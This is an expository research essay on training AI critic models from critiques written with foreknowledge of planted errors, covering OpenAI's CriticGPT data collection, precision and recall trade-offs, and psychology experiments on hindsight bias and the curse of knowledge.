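# Critique data written with foreknowledge of the error, and whether it teaches AI critics unrealistic detection

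## How critics are trained and where the writer's foreknowledge enters

An AI critic is a model that reads a task and an answer and reports what is wrong with the answer. Its report, called a critique, usually locates an error in the answer and explains it. Critics review code, check mathematical reasoning and help people grade other models' output. They learn from example critiques, whose writers often knew about the error before reading the answer because they had planted it or had a correct solution to compare with. The trained critic will have neither advantage. It is uncertain how much this mismatch affects what critics learn, and the effect probably depends on how developers build the data.

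### Why developers train critics

According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company trains its chat models partly on comparisons, in which people read several responses and say which is better. As ChatGPT improved, its mistakes became subtler and these people had more trouble spotting them. If they overlook a mistake in the response they prefer, training reinforces it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that even specialists often find AI solutions hard to verify. It also describes a 2022 experiment in which people who saw model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did unassisted.

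Quantity has since become a problem as well. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that coding systems soon produce more than people can oversee thoroughly, and report that a critic reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside OpenAI. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports a survey, sponsored by an AI code review vendor, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

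Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This result is only weak evidence about cause. But someone has to spend time checking every report from an AI critic, so it matters a good deal how many of the reports are true.

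### How to tell a good critic from a bad one

Precision is the share of reported errors that are real. Recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports. A reported error that is not there is a false alarm, or, in work on code, a hallucinated bug. A critic can usually buy recall by reporting more, at the price of precision. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the two by asking what a finding is worth on average to the person who reads it. Suppose that a finding is right with probability *p*. It saves *S* if it is right, does damage *D* if it is a false alarm, and costs *V* to check either way. Its expected value is then

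$$pS - (1-p)D - V$$

and a deployed critic should favour the findings for which this is largest. On this reasoning they gave up a modest amount of recall to keep developers' trust.

Recall alone is a poor guide to how well a critic detects errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models check 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest recall, catching 97% of the solutions that contained an error, but it did so by flagging 94.5% of all the solutions, and it cleared only 8% of the sound ones.

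Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of examined answers that contain an error. For example, a critic might flag 80% of faulty answers and 10% of correct ones. If 900 of the 1,000 answers it examines are faulty, it raises 720 true reports and 10 false ones, a precision of almost 99%. If only 100 are faulty, the same critic raises 80 true reports and 90 false ones, and its precision drops to 47%.

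Localization means naming the line or step where the error lies. It is hard to score because competent judges disagree about it. In the physics study, physicists and a pair of debating models labelled solutions independently. They agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79.3% of cases, but where both named a faulty step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time. Calibration is agreement between a critic's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated critic attaches 90% confidence to each of a hundred reports, about ninety of them are right.

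### What a training example contains

Each training example pairs a task and an answer with a critique that the model learns to write. For mathematics, the critiques in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comment on each step of the solution up to the first error, then give a verdict (correct or not), the number of the first wrong step (−1 if there is none) and a corrected solution. Some developers also use ratings of critiques. OpenAI had contractors score critiques on seven-point scales, then trained CriticGPT, its critic for code, to write the kind that people preferred (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

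Without ratings, training is plain imitation. *CriticGEC* (2026), which trains a critic of grammatical corrections to Chinese sentences, uses the standard loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(c_t \mid c_{<t};\, x)$$

Here *x* is the input (the instruction, the original sentence and the proposed correction) and *c*₁ to *c*ₜ are the tokens, or word fragments, of the critique. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each next token of the critique.

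This formula has no term for what the writer of the critique knew, which is where foreknowledge enters. In the mathematical data of Tang and colleagues, the writer is a language model that receives the problem, a student's solution and a reference solution, meaning a correct answer from elsewhere. It studies the reference first and then criticizes the student's solution. Before training, the developers remove the reference from the input, so the critic has to reproduce the critique from the problem and the student's solution alone. The critic may learn to work out remarks that a careful reader could have made without the reference, but it can only learn to guess at remarks that depended on it.

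### One bug, two reviews

A small invented example makes the difference concrete. The task is to write a function `last_k_mean(xs, k)` that returns the mean of the last *k* items in a list. A correct answer divides the sum of those items by *k*. Someone who is building training data edits that answer to read:

```python
def last_k_mean(xs, k):
    return sum(xs[-k:]) / len(xs)
```

The person who made the edit then writes the critique:

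> The function divides by `len(xs)`, the length of the whole list, when it should divide by `k`.

A second reviewer sees the task and the function, does not know whether anything is wrong, and keeps a record:

> The slice looks suspicious, since negative indices are easy to get wrong. With `xs=[1,2,3]` and `k=2`, the result is 1.67 and it should be 2.5. But `xs[-2:]` gives `[2,3]`, so the slice is fine. The function divides the sum, 5, by 3 when it should divide by `k`. With `k=0`, `xs[-0:]` is the whole list, so the function returns 2.0 as the mean of no items. Dividing by `k` would crash there, and the task doesn't say what should happen.

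The first text is an informed critique, written with foreknowledge of the error. The second is a blind critique, whose writer had to find out whether there was an error and where. Both writers identified the wrong denominator. The blind reviewer began with a mistaken suspicion and corrected it with a test. The choice of test was partly lucky, because the faulty function returns the right answer when `k=3`. The blind reviewer also found the problem at `k=0`, which nobody had planted and which the inserter had no reason to look for.

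### Four grades of foreknowledge

The inserter knew everything about the planted error. Other writers know less, and one may know only that `last_k_mean` contains an error. Another may know where it is (in the denominator) or what it is (the wrong length). A writer may instead know the correct answer, either as a bare result (2.5 for the test above) or as a full reference solution. These kinds of knowledge cannot be ranked so that each includes the ones before it, and experiments suggest that they differ quite a lot in value.

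Knowing that an error exists helps weak reviewers most. In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 1,997 chains of reasoning about images, each with exactly one inserted error, and asked models which of four types the error belonged to. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose correctly in 66.65% of cases when told that there was an error, and in 61.39% when it could also answer that there was none. The same change cut LLaMA 4 Maverick's score from 39.46% to 18.13%. Since every chain contains an error, the test cannot show how often the models would report an error in a sound chain.

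A writer can also know where an error is without knowing what is wrong. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) reported that models at the time could not find errors themselves but could correct them once given the location. In a smaller test by Shi and colleagues, on 200 examples, the location helped less. GPT-5.2 answered 80.5% of the original questions correctly when shown the faulty reasoning, 82.0% when also told which step was faulty, and 89.5% when told the type of error instead. The tasks in the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

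In mathematical data, the most common form of foreknowledge is the correct answer, which still leaves the writer much of the work of finding the error. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked models for the first wrong step in students' solutions to school problems. A reference solution raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54.49% to 63.57%, and on harder competition problems from 39.29% to 43.72%. One difficulty is that the student and the reference may solve the problem in different ways, so their steps don't match. Newer models also struggle to locate errors in harder material, even with a reference. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 reference solutions and asked it to quote the faulty sentences in wrong answers to logic puzzles and competition problems. Depending on the task, it quoted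 something within five sentences of a real error in only 57% to 67% of the answers. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) describes critics that sometimes kept their own wrong understanding even after seeing the correct answer.

The physics study separates detecting an error from locating it most clearly. When models were given the correct answer, their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the success rates on faulty and on sound solutions) rose from 0.637 to 0.796, but the share of errors they placed on exactly the right step rose only from 0.261 to 0.379. Yeadon and colleagues point out that a rule that only compares final answers would score 0.888 on detection. They also gave seven of the models sound solutions along with a wrong answer labelled as correct. The share of sound solutions flagged rose by 0.580, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases the model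 placed the error at a step in the middle of the reasoning, where the study's own labels showed no error. Evidently, a reviewer who is sure that a solution is wrong can name a faulty step without having found one.

### Three causes that are easily confused

If a critic trained on informed critiques reports too many errors, one possible cause is the writer's foreknowledge, because the critiques present conclusions without the doubts and tests that would have led to them. Another possible cause is that the errors were deliberately inserted. Inserted errors may differ from natural errors, which a person or model makes while trying to answer correctly, and the critic may learn to spot the marks of insertion. A third possible cause is the prevalence of errors in the training data. If nearly every training answer is faulty, a critic can do well in training by always reporting an error.

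The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Adding correct answers to the training set addresses prevalence but doesn't change the style of the critiques. Having blind reviewers rewrite the critiques wouldn't fix artificial errors. For `last_k_mean`, a developer could give the planted bug to a blind reviewer, wait for a model to write `len(xs)` by mistake and have an informed writer explain it, or mix either kind of example with an equal number of correct functions.

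Existing data sets already partly separate three possible causes of distortion: foreknowledge, a high proportion of faulty examples, and artificial errors. Tang and colleagues used informed critiques of natural errors and trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so foreknowledge is the most likely cause of any distortion. *LEDGE* (2026) trains a critic of generated images on the image generator's own mistakes, but 1,339 of its 1,530 training images are faulty, so prevalence is the obvious concern. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes two small critics that look for misquoted table entries, one trained on another model's own answers and one on errors inserted by simple rules. Comparing them mainly helps to show the effect of artificial errors. CriticGPT's data is a natural starting point, but it is hard to interpret because it combined all three features.

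### The worry and the opposing view

A critic trained on critiques written with foreknowledge of the error may learn to report errors readily and locate them confidently, without the knowledge that justified the writer in doing so. Related work on models that learn from a better-informed copy of themselves gives some support for this concern. *One Symptom, Three Levers (2026)* describes shortcuts that the student learns in training and cannot use afterwards, and *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs? (2026)* finds that students express less uncertainty the more information their teacher has. Psychologists study similar effects in people, including hindsight bias, the tendency to find a known outcome foreseeable, and the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows.

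The opposing view is that foreknowledge makes critiques correct and lets others check them. Tang and colleagues found that their model often "rubber-stamped" wrong answers when it had no reference solution. *ExComm (2026)* gives its critic a reference solution because the critic is otherwise prone to misjudgment. In *CriticSearch (2025)*, a critic agreed moderately less with human judges when the correct answer was removed. McAleese and colleagues add that a known bug gives the people who rate critiques something definite to check them against.

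## How OpenAI's CriticGPT used inserted bugs

CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews Python code, is the best-documented critic trained on inserted errors. Its developers described how they collected the data, what happened when they left out the inserted bugs, and what they thought was wrong with the approach. The model dates from June 2024 and is no longer current. Trębacz and colleagues say that it shaped the methods behind OpenAI's later Codex reviewer but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

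### A predecessor that copied blind critiques

Two years earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), also at OpenAI, trained a model to critique summaries, which they described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Contractors read a passage, some questions about it and several model-written answers, and listed the flaws they found. Nobody had planted errors in these answers, so the contractors were writing blind critiques of natural errors. The model learned to write similar critiques simply by imitating theirs.

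Blind critiques alone don't stop a critic from raising false alarms. In the training examples, each critique came after the word "Yes", the answer to a question about whether the summary had any flaws. The model therefore saw only critiques of summaries that someone had faulted, and when a user requested a critique it produced one even if the summary was perfect. To handle this, Saunders and colleagues had the model separately estimate how likely a summary was to contain a flaw.

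The team used planted flaws to test whether the critic helped people. Someone who sees eight suggested criticisms may accept bad ones, which is hard to detect when there is no agreed truth about how good a summary is. So contractors wrote some answers with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and noted what it was. Other contractors found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critic's suggestions. Knowing the flaw in advance made the outcome easy to check, and CriticGPT's developers applied the same idea to training.

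### How contractors made the data

The code came from data that OpenAI was already collecting to train ChatGPT. A contractor edited one of ChatGPT's answers to introduce a subtle bug, a step that McAleese and colleagues call tampering. In their illustration, the task is to write a function that makes a list of *n* lists. ChatGPT's answer builds *n* separate empty lists, while the contractor's version repeats one empty list *n* times. The two outputs look the same when printed, but in the contractor's version, anything added to one inner list appears in all of them.

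The contractor next wrote an explanation of the bug as if they had caught it in code review. For the list function, they explained that the expression creates several references to the same list. This critique is fully informed, because its writer had inserted the error a few minutes before.

Contractors also had to check that the bug was hard to find by running an existing critic on the altered code three times. If the critic caught the bug every time, they were supposed to try a trickier one. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, for the research team as well as for the critics. The company updated the critic twice during data collection. As a result, much of the data contains bugs that ChatGPT tended to miss, and much of it contains bugs that an early CriticGPT tended to miss.

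The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth, the "gold critique", was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique on overall quality and on several specific questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, missed any other severe problem, or contained a nitpick or a fake problem.

OpenAI used these overall rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rank a critique. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust the critic. The critic writes critiques, the reward model scores them, and training makes the critic more likely to write the kind that score high.

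### Where foreknowledge entered the training

CriticGPT wrote its own critiques from the task and the code alone, and did not learn by copying the contractors' explanations. None of the training steps that McAleese and colleagues describe has it reproduce an informed critique word by word, as the critic trained on Tang and colleagues' mathematical data does. If CriticGPT confidently named a bug it could not see, training would reward this only as often as the guess was right. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a critic learns by imitating a writer with foreknowledge, although people often cite it as the standard example of training on planted bugs.

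Foreknowledge affected the rewards, partly through the gold critique. Contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally admitted that a model had done better. The reward model probably learned some of this bias. It is hard to say which features this would have led it to reward, but the contractors' critiques were shorter, averaging 126 tokens, against 310 for the models' critiques of the same kind of code.

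The rater's knowledge of the bug mattered more, I suspect, than the style of the gold critique.

A contractor who has inserted a bug can easily tell whether a critique names it. Knowing about that bug helps much less in judging the critique's other complaints, which may concern code the contractor never touched. On the test data, raters agreed more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it hallucinated a problem, contained a nitpick or was comprehensive. The training signal was probably less noisy for caught bugs than for false alarms.

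The training data also contained many faulty answers. McAleese and colleagues write that the "large majority" of the data came from tampering, but their statistics on text length suggest a more even mix. Dividing the total number of tokens by the average per answer gives about 7,300 tampered and 5,700 unmodified answers, or 56% tampered. Some of the unmodified answers will have contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, so the share of faulty answers was higher than 56%.

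A critic trained with reinforcement learning is still affected by how common errors are in its training data. When most training answers are faulty, a critic that flags every suspicious line is usually right, so training rewards it for doing so. The same behavior would raise many false alarms where most answers are correct.

### Why OpenAI planted bugs

The developers wanted a method that would also work for long, open-ended tasks where no automatic test can check the answer. They saw several problems with collecting critiques of unmodified answers. Style sways people's preferences, and contractors may struggle to check obscure claims or to notice an important problem that every critique has missed. Many answers also contain no severe problem, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little. A planted bug gives the rater something definite to look for, in code that otherwise resembles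 what a model writes.

Agreement between raters supports this reasoning. When contractors compared two critiques of real, low-rated ChatGPT code without a reference bug, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed significantly more when the code had an inserted bug and they could read its description.

However, raters can also be told about bugs that nobody inserted. OpenAI had a set of natural bugs that contractors had caught and described during ordinary rating work, and it showed those descriptions to raters in the same way. McAleese and colleagues report better agreement whenever raters had a reference description. At least part of the benefit seems to come from the rater's foreknowledge, which a developer could provide without inserting bugs. But someone has to find the natural bugs first, so this approach favours bugs that are easy to find.

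The best evidence for tampering comes from an experiment that left it out. Critics trained only on comparisons of unmodified code did far worse on both natural and inserted bugs. The developers suspect that disagreement between raters had produced a worse reward model. GPT-4 did the scoring, and the results were poor enough that OpenAI didn't run a human evaluation. Leaving out the tampered examples removed the artificial errors, the reference descriptions, the gold critiques and the high prevalence of bugs all at once. The experiment therefore shows that the combination was useful at OpenAI's training budget, but not which part made the difference.

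### A search that forces the critic to quote

A CriticGPT critique consists of passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. OpenAI exploited this format after training, in a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. The procedure begins the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to pick a passage and say something about it. It samples four continuations, and the two that the reward model scores highest go on to the next round. There the procedure adds another opening marker to each and samples four continuations of both. After four rounds it has 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates, and it picks the one with the highest value of

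$$r + \lambda h$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of quoted passages and *λ* is a bonus for each passage. For example, take a critique that scores 1.2 and quotes two passages, and another that scores 0.8 and quotes four. With *λ* at 0.1 the shorter one wins by 1.4 to 1.2. With *λ* at 0.3 the longer one wins by 2.0 to 1.8.

Raising *λ* makes critiques more comprehensive but also adds false alarms and nitpicks, so the developers can choose a balance without retraining the critic. They tried settings that gave between two and five quoted passages on average, and used four for most of their results. They don't know which balance would be best for the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. The same search also made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but could not make them highly precise.

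Every candidate starts with a forced quotation, so the search always returns a critique that flags some part of the code. This is harmless on test sets where all the code is faulty, but on correct code it resembles the behaviour of the earlier summary critic, which reported a flaw whenever someone asked for one.

### Results on natural bugs

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs that OpenAI had held back for testing than human reviewers did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about fifty minutes on each critique and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and also to their limited knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty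 of the bugs.

The natural bugs are a better test of whether the training was useful beyond planted errors. On these bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The 63% in the paper's abstract is the comparison with humans, while the 63% in OpenAI's announcement is the comparison with ChatGPT. Raters preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT to those by people working alone 60.4% of the time.

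ChatGPT had received more training than CriticGPT, so the developers also built a version of ChatGPT with an amount of training similar to CriticGPT's. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than that version. Training on data made largely from inserted bugs evidently helped CriticGPT detect natural ones, at least compared with training on general chat data.

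*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that these results report a preference or a comparison between critiques, rather than recall alongside a false alarm rate. The natural bugs were also limited to ones that a person had already caught. They were less severe than the inserted bugs and easier for people to spot, and they don't show how CriticGPT behaves when the code is correct.

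In a harder test, the developers gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one that had passed the tests and one that had failed, and asked them to pick the correct one within 20 minutes without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic, without the search, did not help significantly. The model had needed a great many attempts to find any correct solution to these problems, and the developers suspect that a single critique used too little computing power by comparison.

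### False alarms and "flawless" answers

People working alone wrote far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT or ChatGPT. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, and teams of a person and CriticGPT produced more than people alone but fewer than CriticGPT alone. In these teams, contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The developers still describe CriticGPT's absolute rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as "quite high".

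In one published sample, the task is to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly points out that a directory with a similar name would pass the check. CriticGPT also criticizes the function for opening files only for reading, which it says "could create unintended vulnerabilities", although the task never mentions writing. It describes the real security hole and the doubtful problem in much the same tone.

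Even so, CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than ChatGPT, which is evidence against the idea that any use of foreknowledge in training makes critics report too many problems. Without the search, CriticGPT had much higher precision than ChatGPT but lower recall. It probably raised fewer false alarms because raters could mark a critique down for inventing problems, a correction that a critic gets no benefit from if it only copies informed critiques. However, ChatGPT is a general assistant, and the study had no critic trained on blind critiques for comparison.

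The experiment closest to a test on ordinary answers used ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of it not code. CriticGPT, again without the search, critiqued a large number of these answers. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave such answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

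CriticGPT found real mistakes that people had missed, but the two percentages are imperfect measures of its effect. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported something, and the reviewers had read its argument before deciding. About three-quarters of the reports led to no such drop in the rating, though some of those may have been true but minor.

### What the inserted bugs cost

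The clearest sign of damage from artificial errors is that the version of CriticGPT without the search learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs, as McAleese and colleagues found. Relative to ChatGPT, it did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. On natural bugs it could even be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, which the developers attributed to its greater caution and smaller training budget. Training had fitted the critic to the kinds of mistake that contractors think of making, which is a different failure from reporting too much.

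OpenAI also checked whether tampering left obvious marks in the code by training classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models did poorly, and performance rose smoothly with size. This rules out a trivial giveaway, but a large classifier might succeed either by finding the bug or by recognizing signs of a contractor's editing. The critics did not depend on the same cues, since they still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

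McAleese and colleagues call the difference between inserted and natural errors a key issue. They suggest training models to insert the bugs, hoping this will produce mistakes closer to those that models really make. That may not be enough by itself. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports that a model that learned to fix bugs written by another model got better at fixing those bugs, but the gains did not reliably transfer to realistic ones.

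The study also left out errors that have no single location. A contractor who inserts a bug by editing a piece of code knows exactly where it is, and CriticGPT's format ties each comment to a quoted passage. But real bugs can be spread over many lines. For example, one function might save times in the local time zone while another reads them as universal time, and neither is wrong on its own. The study therefore doesn't show whether CriticGPT would have described the conflict or attributed the bug to whichever line it quoted.

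## What experiments show about people who already know the answer

OpenAI asked contractors who had just inserted a bug to explain it as if they had caught it in code review. To do this faithfully, they had to imagine how the code looks to a reviewer who doesn't know about the bug. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1970s, mostly with questions about history, puzzles and blurred pictures. People are generally bad at it, but how bad depends heavily on the task, and some of the best-known effects were much smaller when other researchers repeated the experiments.

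### Fischhoff's three experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) is the classic demonstration of hindsight bias. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage came with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of the four received false information. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

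In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher average probability when they believed it had happened. The mean increase was 10.8 percentage points. For a British victory, the average estimate rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. Fischhoff also expressed the change as a ratio of odds. If *p* is the estimate of the uninformed group and *q* that of the informed group, the ratio is

$$\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

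For the British victory, this is 1.34 divided by 0.51, or about 2.6. The average over all the outcomes was 1.96, so hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. True and false reports both had this effect. Yeadon and colleagues saw something similar in models that received a wrong answer labelled as correct.

The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that the British officers became cautious only after sharp defeats averaged 5.78 among students who believed the British had won, 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 among those who knew no outcome. For critiques, this shift in perceived relevance may matter more than the shift in probabilities. Someone who knows that `last_k_mean` has the wrong denominator will probably treat the slice as irrelevant, whereas the blind reviewer found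 it suspicious enough to test.

This is not necessarily a mistake, since a person who learns that the British won may reasonably conclude that conditions favoured them more than the passage suggested. Fischhoff's second experiment therefore asked 80 students, all of whom had read an outcome, to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of people who hadn't known it, which was not significantly less than the 10.8-point difference in the first experiment.

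In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who didn't know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome overestimated the probability that the others had assigned to it, guessing 8.7 points higher on average than those who had read none. They also expected the others to have seen the same facts as relevant. Fischhoff concluded that people are either unaware of how knowing the outcome has affected their judgment or unable to undo the effect, but the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

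Most students in the third experiment also gave reasons for their estimates, and those who knew the outcome gave more reasons than those who didn't. Fischhoff suggested that knowing what happened may help people know where to look for reasons and what to accept as a reason. If so, a critic who already knows the error could write a longer and better supported critique than one who doesn't, without being any better at finding errors.

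### Replications and the size of the effect

The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online register, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues followed the second experiment very closely with 890 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.60. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. At 0.60, a randomly chosen informed person gives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen uninformed one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if knowledge made no difference. The same team repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), with 608 people and judgments about the future, and found an effect of 0.40.

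The register's two failures are Pinto (2024) and Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*. Seda and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between informed and uninformed judgments. Pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. Their abstract gives a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, but 0.12 is so far from the middle of that range that one of the figures is probably a misprint.

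These two failures may not be independent. The Brazilian replication study *Inaction Inertia Effect* (2026) has a co-author, Leonardo Restani Seda Pinto, who appears as Leonardo Seda in another listing of the same paper. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues also report their main result in almost identical words, so both probably describe a single project.

It isn't clear why the results differ. Sample size alone probably doesn't explain it. If the Brazilian team divided its participants evenly among the five conditions of the original design, each group had about 86 people. Comparing two groups of that size would detect an effect of 0.60 nearly always and one of 0.39 about 70% of the time. The materials may work better with some readers than others. According to *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012), an earlier comparison across four continents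 found the bias in everyone except Germans and Dutch people, perhaps because they were more familiar with the materials.

Meta-analyses suggest a small to moderate effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0 and 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome they learned about. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. Both analyses found larger effects for general-knowledge questions, such as the height of a building, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events and case histories. Of their 95 studies, 83 were published, so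 their average may be somewhat too high if journals preferred positive results.

Some evidence from ordinary scientific work gives reason not to assume that hindsight bias appears whenever someone knows an outcome. If hindsight makes results seem expected, researchers who registered their predictions in advance should be more willing to admit surprise. But in a survey of 351 people presenting conference posters, which Rubin discusses in an essay on preregistration, there was practically no relation between registering a study and how expected its results seemed afterwards (a correlation of −0.01). The survey relied on self-reports.

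### The curse of knowledge

The curse of knowledge is broader than hindsight bias, since it covers anything one person knows and another doesn't, not just outcomes. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber introduced the term in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). One group of students forecast companies' earnings from past figures. A second group, who knew the actual earnings, predicted the first group's forecasts and then traded assets whose value depended on those forecasts. The informed students would have made more money by ignoring what they knew, but their predictions leaned toward the actual earnings. Market trading reduced the bias by about half.

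In the most quoted example, from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 dissertation at Stanford University, people tapped the rhythm of a well-known song on a table and estimated how likely a listener was to recognize it. The tappers, who could hear the melody in their heads, expected listeners to recognize about half of the songs, but listeners identified only 3 out of 120. The gap is so wide partly because the listeners heard only taps, which leave out nearly everything that identifies a song. Someone reading a faulty line of code has much more information to work with.

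Anagrams are closer to error detection because the solution is obvious once someone has found it. In *Adult Egocentrism* (1996), Kelley and Jacoby asked people how hard anagrams would be for others. When people saw the solution beside the anagram, their judgments matched the real difficulty less well than those of people who had to solve it and could use their own struggle as a guide. Hom and Ciaramitaro (2001), mentioned in Blank, Musch and Pohl's (2007) overview of the field, found that people also misjudged when the solution to an anagram or an insight problem had become obvious.

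Expertise can have a similar effect. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. The experts predicted less accurately than people with intermediate experience, and tended to underestimate the time.

These results support OpenAI's rule that contractors test each inserted bug on an existing critic, because someone who has just inserted a bug is a poor judge of how hard it is to find.

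Later work has considerably reduced at least one of the estimates. In a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom, adults read about a girl called Vicki who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers, and readers estimate how likely Vicki is to look first in each one. Some readers knew that the violin was now in the red container, which stood where the blue one had been. They gave the red container an average probability of 34%, compared with 23% among readers who didn't know where the violin was. Vicki couldn't know where it was, so the difference looked like a curse of knowledge.

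Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions of this experiment with larger samples. Their combined estimate was *d* = 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original. In the largest version, with about 300 people in each condition, the averages were 22.1% and 16.5%. They also questioned whether the task measures a pull toward one's own knowledge, which wouldn't explain why people in two versions rated the red container higher even when they knew that the violin was in the purple one.

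This result can't be taken as an estimate for every kind of foreknowledge. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) found both hindsight bias and false-belief errors across the lifespan, but people who showed more hindsight bias did not tend to make more false-belief errors. The anagram and picture experiments more closely resemble judging how visible a bug is, which requires estimating how a search would go, whereas predicting where Vicki will look requires keeping track of what she believes.

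### Recognizing a picture that one has already seen

Experiments with blurred pictures come closest to looking for a flaw, because there is something to find and the viewer may miss it. In *The "Saw-It-All-Along" Effect* (2004), Harley, Carlsen and Loftus showed people celebrities' faces that gradually became sharper and asked them to name each person as early as possible. Afterwards, the same people saw the clear face and indicated how blurred it had been when they recognized it, or how blurred it could be and still be recognizable to someone else. In both cases, they chose images that were too blurred.

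Wu and colleagues used a similar method to compare different amounts of foreknowledge. They showed 97 people blurred photographs, half of which contained a human, and asked whether each one did. Three groups of 20 evaluators then estimated what share of those people had answered "human" for each photograph. One group saw the clear photograph first, another read a sentence stating whether it contained a human, and the third received no information.

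Evaluators who had seen the clear photograph gave estimates 35 percentage points higher for photographs with a human than for equally ambiguous ones without. The gap was 18 points for evaluators who had only read the sentence and 8 points for those with no information, so knowing the answer does not explain the whole gap in the first two groups. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who have seen the clear photograph know where to look the whole time, while people who have only read the sentence probably still go through several wrong guesses. If the same is true of critiques, a writer who knows only that an answer contains an error should keep more of a searcher's perspective than one who knows the exact line.

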